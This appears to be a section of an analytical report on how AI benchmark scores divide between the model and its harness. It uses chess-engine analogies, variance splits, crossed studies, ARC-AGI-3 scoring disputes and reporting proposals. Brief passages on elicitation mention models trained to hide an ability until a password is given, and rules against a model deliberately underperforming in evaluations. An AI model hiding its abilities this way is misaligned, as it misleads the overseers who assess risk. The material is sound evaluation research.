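Some differences between players may remain when they use engines. Dronov won three finals between 2007 and 2018, which is unlikely to be luck alone. Edwards (2023), who won the 32nd final, says in *Human Champion of Computer Chess* that people came up with the new opening ideas and long-term plans in his recent games, and used computers to check them. He denies that the final was simply won by the best computers. He is explaining his own success, though, and testing his account would require entering the same engines without a person to direct them.

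### Kasparov against Topalov in 1998

Two matches in 1998 are a well-known example of computers making players more equal. Hartston (1998) reported in *Chess* in May that Kasparov had beaten Veselin Topalov 4–0 in a quickplay match without computers. In June, they played six games in León, Spain, with a computer each. According to The Independent's *Chess*, each won two games and two were drawn. Kasparov then won a five-minute play-off in which, according to Polhill (1998) in *Chess*, neither man had time to use his computer.

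These reports confirm the scores, but the scores are weak evidence about the effect of computers. Suppose Kasparov had a 50% chance of winning any game against Topalov, a 40% chance of drawing and a 10% chance of losing, with or without a computer. He would win four games in a row one time in 16, and fail to win a six-game match about one time in eight. Neither result would be very surprising alone, but both together would be.

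The 4–0 score also makes the first match look more one-sided than it was. Hartston shows that in the opening game Kasparov missed a win and Topalov then missed a chance to stay in the game. According to History of Information, both players in León also had a large database of past games, so the engines were not the only new aid. The most likely explanation is still that the computers gave both men much the same ability to calculate, which removed part of Kasparov's advantage.

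### The freestyle tournament of 2005

In freestyle chess, players may use any help they like, including other people. The first big online tournament, in 2005, attracted grandmasters with engines and two Hydra chess supercomputers. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it with three ordinary computers. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that they beat the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov and a strong colleague 2½–1½ in the final. Neither Hydra machine reached the quarter-finals.

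The amateurs were rated 1685 and about 1400, and some of their opponents were rated about 1,000 points higher. The Elo formula predicts that, without computers, they would score about one point in every 300 games against such opponents.

Kasparov concluded that weak players with a machine and a better process could beat strong players with a machine and a worse one. The winners' account, in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005), largely supports him. They usually picked up to three moves, analysed them separately and compared the results in different engines, mainly Shredder and Fritz. They had studied how each engine evaluated certain kinds of position, and they looked for consequences beyond the engines' search depth. In the deciding win, they rejected the move that almost every engine ranked first and chose one that forced Dobrov to move his queen out of the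 way before he could advance his centre pawns, which they thought was his only sensible plan.

But they also won that game through preparation. Stephen had played hundreds of practice games with the opening, and his preparation lasted until White's 18th move. By about then, the pair had more time on their clock than at the start, while Dobrov had used several minutes. So their success reflects work done before the tournament as well as skill with engines during it.

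Luck can also affect the result of a single knockout tournament, and some people suspected that the pair had secret help from a grandmaster, which the pair denied. ChessBase reports that Cramton later qualified for the final of the eighth tournament in the series, which suggests repeatable skill.

Two years later, people could still improve on an engine's play. *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (ChessBase, 2007) reports that a 32-processor machine playing alone won the preliminary round of the sixth tournament. The machine came only sixth in the final, according to Nickel's *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (2007). The engine programmer Vasik Rajlich won the final with his wife Iweta, an international master. Engines then had weaknesses that a careful user could find. Today's engines have far fewer, so a correspondence player's skill in handling one now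 makes less difference to the result.

### Scores near the ceiling

Benchmark scores can bunch together, as correspondence chess results do. For example, GPT-6 Astra's scores in the Provider Adapter harness are all so close to 100% that they are almost no use for measuring the effect of reasoning effort.

The cause is different, however. A modern engine finds the moves itself, so a beginner who copies them plays as well as the engine. The Provider Adapter harness only gives the model a better memory, and Astra's scores are close together because the test has become too easy for it.

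A weaker model does not get the same result from general tools. Claude Opus 4.7 had memory and code execution in the OpenClaw harness but scored only about 5%.

Chess organisers have tried two ways of telling stronger players from weaker ones again. The Top Chess Engine Championship, a contest between engines, starts games from unbalanced positions, which makes draws less likely. Nickel's article announced a correspondence tournament to test finer scoring. According to readers' comments on the article, a win is scored 5–0, a draw in which one side has more material 3–1, and an equal draw 2–2.

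One reader objected that the side with more material is not always closer to winning. Benchmark organisers have the same problem if they rank perfect scores by cost or number of actions. A finer score is useful only if it still measures part of what the benchmark is meant to test. In ARC-AGI-3, which is about learning efficiently, the number of actions meets that condition but the price of the run does not.

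### Writing an engine at the board

A chess tournament could bar players from bringing an engine but let them write one during the game. Each player would get a laptop with a Python interpreter, no chess software and no internet connection. Time spent programming would count on the player's clock.

A simple engine needs three parts. One lists the legal moves. Another gives each position a value, for example by counting a pawn as 1, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9. The third searches ahead, assuming each side chooses its best move.

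If every position has 30 legal moves, looking two moves ahead for each side means examining 30⁴, or 810,000, positions. Alpha-beta pruning, a standard method, skips moves that cannot affect the choice and in the best case examines only about 1,800 positions. A player who knows this method can therefore search much further in the same time.

The result would measure the player's knowledge of chess, programming skill and judgement about how much time to spend on the program. These abilities all belong to the player, but a FIDE rating measures a different mix. A club player who programs well might beat a somewhat stronger player who cannot program, so the organiser should not combine the two kinds of result in one rating list.

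Some players might memorise an existing engine and type it in. The organiser could make this less useful by announcing a new piece on the morning of the game. Memorised search code would still work, but each player would have to program the new piece's moves and decide how much it was worth.

Now suppose the organiser gives everyone the same search code. The players still write the rules and the values, but the result depends less on programming skill and more on how well they judge positions. This makes the contest a better test of judgement but a worse test of calculation, because the organiser's code now calculates for everyone. A faster laptop makes this problem worse because it can search further, and a search that reaches a forced checkmate will find it even for a player whose values are poor.

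| Aid | Who wrote the rules and values? | Who wrote the search? | Closest case in ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought engine | Other people | Other people | A solver that someone else wrote for the game |
| Organiser's search code | The player | The organiser | Schema's built-in search |
| Empty laptop | The player | The player | A blank Python session |

A model's simulator is more like a chess engine that a player writes during the game than one the player buys, because its user is also its author. Kasparov called Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat him in 1997, a human achievement by the IBM team. By the same reasoning, a player who writes an engine during the game deserves the credit for it, and so does a model that works out the rules in its simulator. A bought engine can correct its user's misunderstanding of the position, but a simulator the model wrote contains the model's own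 misunderstandings until a failed prediction exposes them.

A player who writes a chess program may not play as well without it. The program can search further than its author, and programmers can lose to their own engines. The program is still the author's work when a computer runs it. Kasparov describes how Alan Turing worked through a chess program by hand on paper in 1952, before he had a computer to run it. A computer would have followed the same method faster.

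The imaginary tournament is easier than ARC-AGI-3 in one important way, because chess players already know the rules. To make it comparable, the organiser would have to give the players an unfamiliar game without instructions and count every move they used to learn how the pieces worked. A player who finished with a working engine would have shown that they learned the rules, even if the organiser's search code chose the winning moves.

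## How can the two contributions be separated?

Researchers can separate the model's contribution from the harness's by running every model in every harness on the same tasks, several times each, and calculating how much of the variation in scores goes with the model, how much with the harness, and how much with neither alone. The result holds only for the models, harnesses and tasks in the experiment. In two 2026 studies of the same coding benchmark, the model accounts for 94% of the variation in one and 3% in the other.

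### The crossed design

In what statisticians call a crossed design, every model is tested in every harness. Suppose model A scores 40 in a plain harness and 60 in a better one, while model B scores 50 and 90. The overall average is 60. Model A averages 50 and model B 70, so the choice of model moves a score 10 points above or below the overall average. The plain harness averages 45 and the better one 75, so the choice of harness moves it by 15. Together, these effects predict 60 + 10 + 15 = 85 for model B in the better harness, but it scores 90. The extra 5 points are an interaction, which means this pair does better than the averages for its model and harness predict.

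Scores also vary between identical runs. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, therefore write each run's score as:

score = overall average + model effect + harness effect + interaction + noise

To find how much each part contributes, they square its value for every run and add up the squares. If every pair has the same number of runs, these sums of squares (SS) add up exactly to the total:

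SS_total = SS_model + SS_harness + SS_interaction + SS_noise

In the example, the sums are 400 for the model (29% of the total), 900 for the harness (64%) and 100 for the interaction (7%). With only one run per pair, nobody could tell whether that 7% was interaction or noise.

Generalizability theory, a method from educational testing, uses such splits to estimate how well a result would hold under other conditions. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, apply it to 22 agent benchmarks. For a ranking of models, their formula is:

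reliability = V_M / (V_M + V_MT/n_T + V_MH/n_H + V_E/(n_T × n_H))

V_M is the variance between models. V_MT measures how much the differences between models change from task to task, V_MH measures how much they change from harness to harness, and V_E is the remaining noise. The test uses n_T tasks and n_H harnesses. The formula leaves out the harness's own effect because a harness that adds ten points to every model's score doesn't change their order.

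Adding tasks reduces only the terms divided by n_T. If V_M is 60 and V_MH is 40, a test with one harness cannot have a reliability above 60/(60 + 40), or 0.6, however many tasks it has. Using four harnesses raises the limit to 60/(60 + 10), or about 0.86.

Hardy and colleagues estimate a reliability of 0.94 to 0.99 for ranking fixed pairs of model and harness, but only 0.15 to 0.84 for ranking the models themselves. Even unlimited tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10. The figures for single benchmarks are rough, because six of the nine benchmarks in their main dataset have only two harnesses and many pairs are missing.

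### A split of Rodionov's 16 scores

Rodionov's July ablation tested each of four combinations of model and reasoning effort in each of four versions of one agent. He did not publish a split of the variance, so the one below is this report's own calculation from his 16 average scores. The part for model and effort is the sum of the squared differences between each combination's average and the overall average of 53.4, multiplied by four because each combination has four scores. The calculation for the harness version is the same.

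| Source of variation | Average scores (RHAE, %) | Sum of squares | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and effort | 34.4, 48.1, 58.5, 72.5 | 3,130.0 | 91.8% |
| Harness version | 51.5, 49.8, 53.8, 58.3 | 163.7 | 4.8% |
| Interaction and noise | – | 115.7 | 3.4% |
| Total | – | 3,409.5 | 100% |

The 91.8% consists of about 69% for the model and 23% for reasoning effort.

The last 3.4% could be entirely noise. It corresponds to a typical deviation of 3.6 points per score, and the repeated runs by Lehmann and Vahdati imply almost exactly the same deviation for an average over 25 games. Noise also inflates the harness's share, which would be about 1% by chance even if all four versions were equally good.

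The 5% figure for the harness can't be generalized to all ARC-AGI-3 scores, because the four versions hardly differed in memory or access to code. Changing memory settings alone nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public set.

ARC Prize's test of GPT-6 Astra, which varied memory and reasoning effort, gives almost the opposite split. The same calculation on its twelve semi-private scores gives 85% for the harness, 8% for effort and 7% for the rest. The test had only one model, so differences between models could not contribute.

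### Larger crossed studies

Several teams published larger crossed studies in 2026:

- Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, compared three finished coding harnesses: Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. They ran seven models in all three, four of them on a large set of 447 tasks from SWE-bench Verified.
- Zhang and colleagues, who write a score as B(M, H), ran three models in three harnesses on 100 tasks from the same benchmark, twice each.
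- Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, ran four models in four harnesses on four benchmarks, with four runs of each task.
- Wang and colleagues ran five models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each.
- Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Bench*, ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 general work tasks, once each.

Wang and colleagues published their own shares, averaged over four kinds of task. The other shares in the table come from applying the calculation above to each study's published scores.

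| Study | Tasks | Model | Harness | Interaction and noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Han | SWE-bench Verified, 447 tasks | 94% | 3% | 3% |
| Zhang and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified, 100 tasks | 3% | 88% | 9% |
| *When Agents Fail* | VitaBench (service requests) | 86% | 3% | 11% |
| *When Agents Fail* | Terminal-Bench 2 | 58% | 13% | 29% |
| *When Agents Fail* | SWE-bench, 45 tasks | 34% | 34% | 32% |
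| *When Agents Fail* | LOCA-Bench (long-context planning) | 9% | 67% | 23% |
| Wang and colleagues | Medical tasks | 58% | 12% | 30% |
| Yao and colleagues | General work tasks | 51% | 11% | 38% |

The top two rows differ so much mainly because the teams chose different models and harnesses. Liu and Han's models range from a small open one, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to Claude Opus 5.5, and their harnesses are all working products. Zhang and colleagues chose three models with nearly equal scores on a coding leaderboard and designed their harnesses to differ. Their simplest harness never retries a failed tool call or shortens the history, while their fullest one does both, checks the model's work and can return to an earlier state.

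The repeat runs in Zhang and colleagues' study are also unusually close, differing by at most one point in all nine pairs. Liu and Han cite an earlier study in which ten runs of an unchanged agent on SWE-bench Verified spread over 2 to 6 points, even though the full benchmark has 500 tasks. Zhang and colleagues' repeat runs may therefore understate the noise.

The harness's share also depends on the tasks. *When Agents Fail* used the same models and harnesses throughout, and the harness's share ranges from 3% on VitaBench to 67% on LOCA-Bench. LOCA-Bench requires planning over a long context, and Codex was the best harness on it for every model. This fits the ARC-AGI-3 results, where the largest well-controlled gap also came from how the harness handled a long history.

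Leaving out a few models can change the split a lot. Without the two weakest models in *Harness-Bench*, the model's share falls from 51% to 31% and the harness's rises from 11% to 28%.

Part of a harness's contribution to a score may come from whether the agent gives an answer at all. In two of Wang and colleagues' four kinds of task, the share of questions a model answered varied by up to 54 percentage points between harnesses. On the questions that a model answered in every harness, its scores usually differed by only 2 to 6 points.

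The choice of harness can still matter in practice when its share is small. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that changing the harness moved success rates by at most 8 points but token costs by a factor of 40.

### Why no single sum divides the credit

A harness's contribution can depend on the model it is paired with. In Rodionov's study, replay checks scored 2.27 to 13.05 points higher than textual notes, depending on the model and its effort level.

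This means the credit each change gets depends on which is counted first. GPT-5.4 at high effort with notes scored 34.16, and GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort with replay checks scored 74.78, a difference of 40.62 points. If the harness changes first, it accounts for 5.00 points, and model and effort account for 35.62. If model and effort change first, they account for 38.35 points, and the harness accounts for 2.27. Neither order is more correct. The differences between the gains Rodionov reports could be due to chance, but other studies show the same problem more clearly.

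In an extreme case, changing either the model or the harness can account for the entire difference in scores. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on collecting trade records from an unreliable data service. In one harness, fixed code retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the result. All seven models scored a perfect 1.0 and submitted identical data. In another harness, the models had to do this work themselves. Claude Fable 5 still scored 1.0, but Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.

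Replacing Llama in the bare harness with Fable 5 in the full one raises the score from 0 to 1. Either change alone is enough to do this, so whichever is made first gets credit for the whole point. The scores therefore don't determine how to divide the credit between the model and the harness.

The same harness can help one model and hurt another. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) tested five models in three harnesses on GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants. One harness multiplied the odds of success relative to the baseline harness by about 3.6 for the study's reference model but cut them by more than half for Claude Haiku.

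Liu and Han found that OpenCode scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 hardest tasks, but 9 points lower with Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set. They link the deficit to replies that reached the length limit, which OpenCode does not let the model continue.

### A lesson on noise from τ-bench

In their September 2026 paper, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues also report a small crossed experiment on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer. They tested three models in each of the four harnesses that come with the benchmark, using the same 15 retail tasks. The table gives the share of tasks solved.

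| Harness | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-calling | 0.733 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Few-shot | 0.733 | 0.533 | 0.600 |
| Act | 0.667 | 0.600 | 0.667 |
| ReAct | 0.533 | 0.467 | 0.400 |

The largest change from switching harnesses was GPT-4o's drop from 0.667 to 0.400, or four tasks. But when the team reran Sonnet in the tool-calling harness with nothing changed, its score rose from 0.733 to 0.867, or two tasks, half as large a change.

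Picking the largest gap makes this problem worse. If every pair varies as much as Sonnet did, the best and worst of four equally good harnesses would differ by about two tasks on average. The observed gaps are three tasks for Sonnet and Haiku and four for GPT-4o, and none is statistically significant by itself. But ReAct does look worse than the other harnesses, because it came last for all three models.

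Zhang, Motaali and colleagues also conclude that the ranking of the models depends on the harness, because GPT-4o ties with Sonnet in Act but comes last in ReAct. The evidence for this is weak, since the interaction between model and harness in the table is no larger than noise of this size would produce.

The experiment also shows why shares from different studies may not be comparable. The harness accounts for 2.9% of the variation in individual task results, and the model for 0.8%. For the 12 averages in the table, the shares are 70% and 19%. Most of the variation in individual results comes from chance and from some tasks being harder than others, and averaging removes much of it.

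Liu and Han compared the effect of changing the harness with the variation between reruns of the same harness. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the harness typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same harness. They calculate that a test with 45 tasks would detect a difference of a dozen points only about half the time, while a test with 445 tasks would detect a difference of about five points 80% of the time.

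### Do model rankings survive a change of harness?

Models with very different scores usually keep their order when the harness changes, but closely matched models often switch places. On Liu and Han's larger set, Claude Opus 5.5, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B finished in that order in all three harnesses. In *Harness-Bench*, GPT-5.6 Sol came first in six of seven harnesses and second in the other. Among the closely matched models behind it, DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranked second in Codex and eighth in OpenClaw.

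The GAIA results follow the same pattern. By the study's estimates, each of the three strongest models leads in one of the three harnesses, while Claude Sonnet comes fourth and Claude Haiku last in all three. Each of Zhang and colleagues' three models also led in one harness, but the models were never more than five points apart.

*The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models on banking conduct rules. One Qwen model was the most compliant in one harness, at 93.6%, and the least compliant in another, at 82.1%. The evidence that the harness affected the models differently fell just short of statistical significance.

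*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) argues that rankings stay roughly stable even when scores change, because it is hard to build a harness that lifts a weak model above a much stronger one. Most of these results agree, but there are exceptions. On the 45 SWE-bench tasks in *When Agents Fail*, MiniMax M3 beat DeepSeek V4 Flash by 31 points in OpenCode and lost to it by 6 in Codex. The scores are averages over four runs, so chance in a single run is unlikely to explain the reversal.

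In Rodionov's ARC-AGI-3 study, GPT-5.5 outscored GPT-5.4 at the same effort setting in all four versions of the agent. But those versions had similar memory, and GPT-5.5 was much stronger than GPT-5.4. Running several closely matched models in both the Standard and Provider Adapter harnesses would be a harder test of whether ARC-AGI-3 rankings depend on the harness.

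## Which score suits which purpose, and what should be reported?

Someone comparing models needs scores from one fixed harness, while a buyer choosing a product needs scores from the harness they will use. Someone judging whether a model is dangerous needs scores from the best harness a capable user could build. A model can therefore have several correct scores on one benchmark, and readers can tell them apart only if the publisher reports the harness and a few other conditions with each score.

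| Decision | Suitable harness | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Compare models | The same one for every model | It may suit some models better than others |
| Choose a product | The one the buyer will use | The test tasks may differ from the buyer's |
| Judge danger | The best one a capable user could build | A low score may only show a poor harness |
| Track progress | An unchanged one, or both old and new when it changes | A change of harness can look like a better model |

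### Comparing models

AI institutes from ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, including the US, the UK and the EU, published shared guidance in July 2026. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* separates how a tester grades answers from how the model produces them. Grading should always be the same for every model. How far to standardise the way models produce answers depends on the purpose, because a prompt that works badly with one model reveals little about what that model could do with a better prompt.

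ARC-AGI-3 meets the condition on grading, since RHAE works the same way in every harness. The dispute is about how the model produces its moves. A fixed harness removes one difference between models, but Zhang et al. and Gorinova et al. point out that it may suit some models better than others.

Testing every model in two fixed harnesses is a partial solution. If model A beats model B in both, the ranking probably doesn't depend on a quirk of one harness. If the order changes, the publisher should report that instead of choosing a winner.

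Changing the harness for only one model is worse than using an imperfect harness for both. In July, The Decoder reported OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten Claude Opus 5 by 38.3% to 30.2%. Sol played the public games with OpenAI's preferred settings, while Opus 5 played the semi-private games in the official harness, so these scores don't show which model is better at the games.

Testers also need to apply the same rules about what an agent may do. The US standards agency NIST suggests that benchmark designers set standard expectations for what agents may use, which makes results more comparable and cheating easier to catch. Otherwise, one tester may treat a web search for the answer as cheating while another counts it as good use of tools.

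### Choosing a product

A buyer needs to know how the model will perform in the software they will use. OpenAI advises developers to keep its models' reasoning, switch on compaction and use its newer programming interface. It also recommends comparing models on tests run with these settings, because the settings best match ChatGPT and Codex.

This is good advice for someone choosing between Codex and a rival product, but it is less useful to a company that plans to run the model in its own software. If that software deletes old messages, a test that also deletes them will predict the model's performance better than one that uses OpenAI's settings.

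The right score also depends on the tasks the model will be used for. TNW reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 each 67 points on its coding agent index. On ARC-AGI-3, however, Astra scored about twice as high as Opus 5 in the same official harness. A company buying a coding assistant would learn more from the coding index, though both benchmarks test agents.

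### Judging danger

A high score shows that a model can do a task, but a model that scores low in one harness may still succeed in another. For example, Claude Opus 4.6's official score on the TR87 variant was zero, but the model nearly mastered the game in the Duke harness. A tester who had seen only the official score might have concluded that the model couldn't learn the game.

Safety researchers use "elicitation" to mean bringing out what a trained model can do. According to *The Elicitation Game*, researchers have repeatedly found hidden abilities in models, sometimes long after release. The study tests elicitation methods on models its researchers trained to hide an ability until someone enters a password. Because the researchers know the ability is there, they can tell when a method misses it.

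In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, the UK's AI Security Institute lists a Python interpreter and an agent harness among its elicitation techniques. It warns that testers who leave out such techniques may seriously underestimate what skilled or malicious users could achieve. It also cites research in which elicitation improved performance about as much as using five to twenty times more training compute.

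The institute adjusts its tests for attackers with different levels of technical skill, subject knowledge and access to computers. A score obtained with the best possible harness may therefore overstate what a beginner could do. But once an expert publishes a good harness, a beginner can download it, so testers should also consider which harnesses are already available.

The EU has the most specific rules. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission describes a voluntary code, published in July 2025, that companies can follow to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the whole code, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter.

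The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires companies to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation when they assess serious risks. They must minimise the chance of underestimating the model, including the chance that it deliberately performs badly. Its suggested methods include changing the harness, tools, prompts and amount of computation, as well as further training.

It also requires, at a minimum, that the elicitation be at least as good as what the relevant malicious users could manage, and that it match how people are likely to use the model, for example with an equivalent harness and tools. In its guidance on AI agents, the European Commission cites this part of the Code as one of the provisions that cover a model's use as an agent.

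These standards could apply to the abilities that ARC-AGI-3 tests. The Code lists learning new tasks and long-term planning among the abilities that could contribute to serious risks. A score from a harness with memory, code execution and a simulator is more relevant to a company assessing these abilities than one from the Standard harness. The company would still need other tests, because skill at small puzzle games is weak evidence about real-world harm.

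The Code also relies on comparisons between models, which need consistent harnesses. A company may treat a new model as "similarly safe" to an older one if, among other conditions, the new model scores no higher on simple benchmarks. The company then doesn't need outside evaluators for that risk. If the older model was tested in a stronger harness, the new model could pass this check even if it is more capable. The Code requires good elicitation for these benchmarks, but the clause does not mention using the same harness for both models.

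NIST's draft guidance, AI 800-2, covers elicitation under the term "performance optimisation". In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST invited comments on the draft until 31 March 2026 and said that consistent practices for AI evaluation were only beginning to emerge. The International Network's own guidance builds on the draft.

The network warns that testers can overestimate a model as well as underestimate it. If they improve a harness on the same tasks they use for the final score, they may fit it to those tasks. The network calls this one of the most common and serious mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests exploring with two to five tasks, tuning on 70–80% of the tasks and keeping the rest for the final test.

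This split doesn't work well for the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games. It would leave only five to seven games for the final test, so failing one completely would lower the score by 14 to 20 points. It would be better to tune on all the public games and have ARC Prize run the final test on the semi-private ones.

### Tracking progress

To measure progress over time, testers should keep the harness the same. If they have to change it, they should run some models in both versions. Suppose last year's model scored 40% in the old harness and this year's scores 60% in a new one. If last year's model scores 55% in the new harness, then only 5 of the 20 points come from the newer model.

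Testing a single model in both harnesses isn't enough to convert other models' scores. Astra gained 35.9 points from the Provider Adapter harness at max effort and 80.5 at low effort, so nobody can estimate a newer model's Standard score by subtracting a fixed number from its Provider Adapter score. ARC Prize would need to test several models of different strengths in both harnesses.

Small changes matter too. ARC Prize rewrote its system prompt in June without retesting the models it had already scored. Version numbers would at least make such changes visible. The International Network recommends a numbering system that distinguishes major changes to a test's design from small additions and corrections.

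Changing the harness can also interfere with ARC Prize's check for leaks. ARC Prize watches the gap between scores on the public and semi-private sets, because a narrowing gap could mean that the semi-private games have leaked. But the gap also narrows when a better harness brings both scores close to 100%. The check is therefore informative only when the gaps being compared come from the same harness and the scores are well below 100%.

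### How ARC Prize's rules changed

ARC Prize went from one official test condition to two within six months. Before releasing ARC-AGI-3, it had set up ARC Prize Verified to certify scores on hidden tasks. ARC Prize said companies' own figures were hard to compare because they were often based on different data and prompts. It also recruited a panel of academics to audit its testing.

In March 2026, ARC Prize launched its official leaderboard, which it described as using no harness. Every model had the same system prompt and no tools. *ARC-AGI-3* states that public-set scores will never appear on this leaderboard. Developers can report scores from their own harnesses on a separate community leaderboard, but ARC Prize does not normally verify these scores and warns against treating them as evidence of progress towards general intelligence.

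On 29 July, OpenAI objected that deleting Sol's reasoning after every move tested the model in conditions it didn't meet in training or in OpenAI's own products. OpenAI added that it had previously traced low scores on another public benchmark to the same cause.

This is a strong argument that Sol's official score understated what the model could do. It does not show that testing each model with its provider's own settings compares the models fairly, because one provider's settings may be better than another's.

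Chollet largely accepted OpenAI's position, allowing general settings that are open to every API user. According to The Decoder, he acknowledged that different settings create "a potential parity issue" but found this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost. He also said ARC Prize and OpenAI had long been discussing how best to test OpenAI's models, particularly with compaction.

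In September, after testing Astra in both the Standard and Provider Adapter harnesses, ARC Prize promised to report both results on its leaderboard from then on, with clear labels. It treats the Standard result as a comparison between models and the Provider Adapter result as a test of what a model can do with its provider's memory features.

ARC Prize's later policy is less definite. As of November, ARC Prize says only that it "may" report results under the two conditions, though it still promises to label them. Its list of recent results has no labels. ARC Prize also notes on its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* that it shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, although all of Astra's semi-private runs cost more.

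Both official conditions leave code execution off by default. ARC Prize also keeps web search off, because a search could leak the semi-private games.

### Is reporting the settings enough?

Chollet's condition lets readers see that two models had different settings, but not how much the difference mattered. Suppose one provider's compaction keeps every rule the model has learned, while another's loses half of them. The first model could win even if the second learns faster. A buyer should count the better compaction as an advantage, but a researcher comparing how well the models learn should not.

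Providers also have a reason to exploit this freedom. Zhang and colleagues note that companies compete on the software around their models, and that disclosure alone may not stop someone from choosing the harness that gives the best result. Outsiders also can't easily check, because they can't see OpenAI's retained reasoning or compacted history.

The best available option is to publish both a Standard score and a Provider Adapter score for every model, as ARC Prize promised in September. The Standard score gives companies without such memory features a common basis for comparison. Adding the second score shows how much a model loses when it has to rely on its own notes. The drawback is the price, about $43,000 for Astra's two runs at max effort.

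A company can also raise a published score by choosing which run to report. TNW reports that OpenAI's announcement of Astra gave an ARC-AGI-3 score of 98.6% in the draft sent to journalists and 99.99% in the published version. ARC Prize measured 98.6% at max effort and 99.9% at high effort, so OpenAI may simply have switched to the best of the six effort levels. A score chosen this way should be reported with the number of effort levels tested, so that readers know it was the best of six.

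Fortune found five other figures that OpenAI changed after publication. OpenAI lowered one rival model's mathematics score from 87.8% to 78%, then raised it to 83%. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI told Fortune that late changes are normal before a launch, and suggested that companies state what changed whenever they revise a published score, which would take almost no effort.

### Proposals for disclosure

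Several groups proposed reporting rules in 2026. Zhang and colleagues suggest a "Harness Card", a seven-part checklist covering where the agent runs, its tools, memory and control loop, the records it keeps, how it checks its work and what it is allowed to do. Gorinova and colleagues have a shorter list but also want an experiment with every leaderboard entry. In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues propose a protocol for registering an evaluation in advance and reporting its results.

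| Proposal | What testers should report | What else they should do |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | The seven parts of the harness | Test at least two models in at least two harnesses |
| Gorinova and colleagues | Versions of the model, harness, test environment and dataset | Change one thing other than the model and report the effect |
| International Network | Model version, provider, code version, settings and uncertainty | Keep full logs and a record of the settings they tried and rejected |
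| Carro and colleagues | Results under a common protocol | Register the evaluation in advance |

The extra experiment is the most valuable of these ideas. Readers can learn from a Harness Card that an agent had a replay check, but not whether the check raised the score. Gorinova and colleagues' rule would require the developer to run the agent again with some part changed. If the benchmark is expensive, the developer could do this on a subset of the tasks, although the result would be less certain.

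Advance registration and records of rejected settings let readers see whether a score comes from the first attempt or the best of many. The network also recommends several trials of each task, whereas ARC Prize runs each test once. If ARC Prize can't afford repeats, it could publish a rough margin of error based on repeated runs of a cheaper model.

These proposals focus on what the harness contains rather than on who supplied each part. This gap is serious for simulators because credit for the score depends on who wrote the rules. A report should therefore name the author of each aid.

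### A model entry for one score

A useful entry can fit in a short table. This one describes Astra's best-known result on ARC-AGI-3, using figures from ARC Prize.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Score | 99.9% RHAE |
| Model version | GPT-6 Astra, tested in September 2026 |
| Reasoning effort | High |
| Harness version | Provider Adapter; exact code version to be added |
| Tools | None enabled by ARC Prize; tools behind OpenAI's interface can't be ruled out |
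| Who wrote the aids | OpenAI wrote the retained reasoning and compaction features |
| Game set | 55 semi-private games |
| Attempts | One run |
| Selection rule | Best of six effort levels; the other five scored 96.7% to 98.6% |
| Cost | $18,817, or about $342 per game |
| Same model and effort in another harness | 54.8% in the Standard harness |
| Tester | ARC Prize |

The last two rows add slightly to the usual lists. The score in another harness is there so that readers don't take 99.9% as a fixed property of Astra. The tester's name matters because developers benefit from high scores for their own systems.

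For an agent with a simulator, the authorship row would need more detail. For Rodionov's version with replay checks, for example, it would credit Rodionov with the template files, the replay programs and the instruction to use them, and the model with the rules of each game. The entry for the selection rule would record any reruns, such as Rodionov's reruns after technical failures or the reruns of weak games in Schema.
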